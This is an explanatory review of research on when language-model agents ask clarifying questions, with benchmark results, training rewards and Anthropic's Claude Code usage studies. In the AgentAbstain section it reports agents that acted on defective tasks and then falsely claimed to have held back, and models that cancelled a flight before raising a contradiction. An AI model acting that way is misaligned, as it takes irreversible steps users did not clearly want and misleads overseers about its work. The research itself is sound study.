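Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, the dataset Berant and colleagues also used. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous, with about four possible meanings each.

Most models often identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer the same questions, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The Claude 3.5 models asked most often, but they included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made the models ask even less, although they could not learn from any passage which meaning the human had in mind.

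The models are probably worse at recognising ambiguity than the 60–80% suggests. Most of them did noticeably worse on the unambiguous questions, so part of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. If a model misjudged half of the 425 unambiguous questions and asked for clarification whenever it saw ambiguity, it would ask about 210 unnecessary clarifying questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. The models also asked rarely partly because the prompt told them to answer. They are old by now, with none newer than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

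Sometimes a model doesn't ask a clarifying question because it doesn't detect the ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only the 2016 film would find just one answer, so it would have no reason to ask which film the user meant.

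CircleClar estimates how many answers a model has available. The model lists possible answers, then writes a more specific question for each one, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" The model answers each question several times, and CircleClar keeps the original answer if the model reliably returns to it. The number of answers kept helps determine whether the model should answer, ask or abstain. CircleClar recovered the set of available answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. But a model with only one available answer may still be wrong about what the human meant. If the model can search the web, asking which film the human means could be useful even when it has only one answer available.

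### Acting without a clear goal

A wrong guess can do more damage when a model uses tools than when it only answers questions. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested an extreme case by replacing the task description with "xxxx" partway through a task, leaving the record of earlier actions and the current surroundings unchanged. The prompt explicitly allowed the agent to ask for clarification. They collected ten responses per model in each situation, using 150 situations from ALFWorld (simulated household chores), 150 from ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and 100 from WebShop (simulated online shopping).

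| Share of responses that asked about the task | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 18.7% | 63.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.5% | 56.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.1% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

In nearly all the other responses, the agent took an action. In some, it noted that the task was missing and acted anyway. The agents acted more often when the surroundings suggested an obvious next step. For example, a WebShop agent that has selected a colour and a size can tell that the next step is to buy, but not whether this is the right product. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was an obvious next step and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a place.

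The test counts every action as a failure to ask, including harmless ones. Opening a cupboard to look inside is reasonable while a goal is unclear, but buying a product is not. The high rates in WebShop are therefore more worrying than those in ALFWorld, at least where the next step was a purchase.

Liu and colleagues also found a possible cause unrelated to annotators. Developers often fine-tune agents on recordings of successful tasks. If the recorded agent picks a size and then buys, a model can predict the purchase from the sequence of clicks without checking what the human wanted. When the researchers fine-tuned seven models this way, the models generally paid less attention to the task description and more to their current surroundings as training went on. When the researchers swapped in a different task, later versions of the models were usually more likely than earlier ones to repeat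 the recorded action, even though it was now wrong. Adding a penalty that kept the models sensitive to the task raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate in unfamiliar settings from 42.5% to 47.6%. This shows that the model used the task description better, but not that it asks when the description is missing.

An agent that always asks would get full marks on a test that contains only defective tasks. To avoid this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *AgentAbstain* from 263 pairs of tasks. One version in each pair is complete, and the other has a single defect, such as a missing detail, conflicting constraints or a broken tool. The agent has to carry out the first and refrain from acting on the second. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that never acts, and random choice can't score above 25%. The researchers tested 17 models, once on each task.

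| Model | Both versions right | Complete version right | Defective version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Average of 17 models | 45.7% | 80.6% | 59.1% |

The two best models had almost the same score but made different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted when it should have stopped more often than Opus 4.7, which failed almost a quarter of the complete tasks. Being good at the tasks didn't help models notice defects. A model that completed one version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to get the other right.

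These scores count both refusing and asking as holding back, so they don't measure how often a model asks. On the pairs with an ambiguous instruction, which are closest to the traveller's problem, GLM-5 scored highest at 53.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3%. Each kind of defect has only 30 to 39 pairs, so differences between models on a single kind are uncertain.

When a task was defective, the agents held back and told the human about the problem in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8% they took no harmful action but didn't explain the problem, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have held back. One task asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, with contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven of the models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction, so asking about it could no longer save the original seat. For defects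 that came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the evidence. The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

Language models wrote the tasks and environments, and a language model judged the agents' replies. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and considered 94–98% of them well designed.

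### What happens when the agent asks

Asking clarifying questions can improve an agent's performance a lot. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created incomplete versions of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Models performed up to 74% better on these when they interacted with the user than when they did not. If an agent solved 20 problems in 100 without asking, a relative gain of that size would bring it to about 35. The typical gain was smaller, and an agent benefits only if it notices that something is missing and asks about it.

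The answer to a clarifying question also has to be useful. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) separates finding out what the human wants from doing it. A simulated human begins with a vague request. In one example, she says "I need something to keep him busy" when she wants a toy excavator for a child of three or over. The agent can talk to the human for up to 15 turns and decides when to begin the task. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 possible tasks or products, one of which is right. The agent succeeds if it ranks the right one first when it begins the task, which would happen by chance 6.7% of the time.

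Fourteen models had average success rates of 22% in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. With complete instructions, all of them scored between 81% and 88% in shopping, so they could do the task itself. GPT-5.4 usually committed after one or two turns. Qwen3.5-9B took six to eight turns and did about equally well, scoring 16% in shopping compared with 13% for GPT-5.4, while both scored 25% in coding. Asking more questions is therefore not enough. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible, so they might do better with more reasoning.

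As a human comparison, Dai and colleagues had 50 people take the agent's place for five products, this time with a more specific opening request. People identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for a typical one. The standard errors are 7 points for people and 6 for the best model, so chance could explain the gap between them. The gap between people and the typical model is less likely to be due to chance. Results varied a lot by product. Half of the models always identified the right dog treats, which people did only 67% of the time, but the models almost never found the right travel mug.

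In a further test that helps explain the difference, the models read transcripts of the people's conversations and guessed the product. The typical model's success rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could interpret good answers well enough, but their own questions had not elicited them.

### Training models to ask

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in its prompt to ask. Su and Cardie cite a 2022 study in which a prompt got a model to choose between answering and asking, and a 2023 study in which, without such a prompt, ChatGPT often failed to ask about ambiguous requests. But agents that were allowed to ask still acted on "xxxx", and telling Berant and colleagues' model the penalty for a question did not help until they trained it. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that hand-written instructions are tied to the situations their author had in mind.

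Another approach changes what the training labels measure. Tang and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Knox and Choi that simulates the next turns of a conversation and uses them to teach a model when to ask. In the traveller's case, the simulator would reply "the cheap one" and the agent would book the train. Annotators could then compare this booking with the guess, which removes the disadvantage questions have when annotators rate each reply alone.

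Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the outcome of the whole conversation. Their score has the form

$$1.5\,\hat r-0.02\,T$$

where $\hat r$ is 1 if the right product is at the top of the agent's final ranking and 0 if it is at the bottom, and $T$ is the number of turns. With these weights, moving the right product up one place is worth about five extra turns. They tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with these results in shopping:

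| | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product at the top | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Average number of turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |

Training made the agent somewhat better at finding the product and much less likely to be confidently wrong, but it still committed to a wrong product more than three-quarters of the time. The drop in confident errors is useful if the agent or the human acts on the uncertainty. The untrained agent reduced its measured uncertainty the most, often by settling on the wrong product, so a reward for becoming more certain would have favoured it even though it was the worst of the three.

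*SpeakRL* rewards a model for asking good clarifying questions. The model writes out its reasoning about what is unclear and marks any question for the human. It earns one reward for using this format correctly and another when a second language model rates the question as relevant, clear and specific. Neither reward depends on whether the task succeeds. Acikgoz and colleagues trained the model on 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. Its success rate with simulated humans rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the conversations did not get longer. Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger model, reached 44.1%. However, the researchers derived the training conversations from MultiWOZ, which they also used for testing, and Claude had no such preparation.

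A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and add a separate clarifier, a model whose only job is to decide whether to ask and what to ask. Deng and colleagues built one for τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Each time the agent uses a tool, the clarifier looks at the result and may put a question to the human. Let $G$ be the human's true goal, written out in $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), and $x$ the conversation so far. The reward for a question $Q$ that gets the answer $A$ is

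$$R=\frac1L\Big[\log P(G\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G\mid x)\Big]$$

This measures how much closer the answer brings the model to the true goal. If the traveller is the time type and answers "flight", the agent's belief in the truth rises from 0.6 to 0.84, for a reward of about 0.33 (with $L=1$ and natural logarithms). If she answers "train" by mistake, the reward is −0.77. Asking nothing earns zero. The average reward over both types and both answers is the expected information gain from the earlier sections, but a model that becomes confident in a wrong goal now loses reward. Computing the reward requires the true goal, which is available in training but not in operation.

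| Clarifier | Questions per task | Success, retail | Success, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Trained on a judge's rating of the question | 2.9 | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Trained on progress towards the true goal | 1.3 | 18.3% | 17.3% |

The untrained clarifier over-asked most clearly here, asking more than four questions per task with no benefit. The version trained on progress towards the goal asked less than a third as many and did better. The gains are small, though, since 3 points on 50 airline tasks is one or two tasks per run. Deng and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.7% across five agents.

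The third row is also relevant to *SpeakRL*, which relied on a judge too. The judge-trained clarifier did as well as the one trained on progress on retail tasks, the only kind used in training, but it did much worse on airline tasks. Training an agent on a judge's assessment of its questions may therefore be enough for familiar kinds of tasks but fail on new ones. *SpeakRL*'s main result doesn't rule this out because it comes from familiar tasks.

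### Simulated and real humans

In all of these training experiments, a user simulator answered the questions, so the agent learned what works with that simulator. Deng and colleagues noticed that if the simulated human reveals the whole goal in reply to "Could you tell me more?", the clarifier has no incentive to learn to ask better questions. They wrote a strict simulator that gives task details only in response to specific, relevant questions. This solves the training problem, but a real traveller might well answer a vague question with everything the agent needs, or ignore a precise one.

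Dai and colleagues checked their simulator by having real people play the buyer, with three models as agents. The agents identified the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% of the time with the simulator. Conversations lasted 13.2 turns with people and 12.5 with the simulator. This is good evidence that the simulator is realistic for shopping when the buyer knows what she wants. It is weak evidence about buyers who are still deciding, because the participants described purchases they had already made. The simulator's design also affects the results, since scores changed noticeably when the simulated buyer's intentions developed differently.

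Simulated humans are especially unsuited to measuring whether an agent asks too many questions. Dai and colleagues say their simulator can't fully capture frustration, distraction, contradictions and reluctance to reveal private details, among other things. Paid participants who have agreed to a conversation may also tolerate 13 turns when a traveller would not. The penalty per turn in a training reward is the designer's guess at how much each turn burdens the user. None of these studies measured how many questions people put up with before they stopped answering or did the job themselves.

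### Questions from deployed coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in their own work in late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 interactive sessions, the agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more often than users interrupted it. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent work without approving each step, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every action in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

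Accounts of the study differ on one comparison. According to the main text, the agent asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on tasks of minimal complexity. The Decoder, a news site, reports the same comparison. Kostov, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, reposts a summary in which the agent asked questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it on the most complex tasks. Both claims could be true, but the main text directly supports only the first. It confirms that questions were more common than interruptions but doesn't give the ratio.

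The agent stopped for several reasons, and many of them had little to do with unclear instructions.

| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% were clearly about what the human had asked for. The choices between approaches may also have revealed preferences, but the human might care little which of two software libraries the agent used. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or to correct it (32%), and in some of these cases an earlier question might have helped. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because they had changed their requirements, which no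 earlier question could have settled.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and it takes the rise in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before starting, may affect the numbers. Claude classified the sessions and its reasons for stopping, and most of the sessions were software work.

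How often an agent asks questions doesn't show whether the questions prevent errors. Suppose two agents each handle 100 tasks, and each would guess wrong on 30 of them. Both ask about 20 tasks and always get a correct answer. The first asks only about tasks it would have got wrong and prevents 20 errors, while the second asks only about tasks it would have got right and prevents none, though it interrupts people just as often. Asking more questions on complex tasks isn't evidence that the questions prevent errors either, because a longer task has more points at which an agent could stop, whether or not it has good reason to.

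Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do (the goal and general approach) and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent made the rest, including about 30% of the decisions about what to do, where a wrong assumption can do the most damage. Of the sessions where the person seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Novices may leave more gaps in their instructions, in which case good questions should help them most, but the study didn't count questions.

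A company could measure how many errors the questions prevent by having the agent act on its best guess in a random sample of the cases where it was about to ask, then comparing the results. It could limit this experiment to work that is easy to undo. In the February study, Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's API to be irreversible. Gulati and colleagues ran a related experiment on benchmarks, supplying missing information at fixed points in a task, but neither study of Claude Code includes such a comparison.
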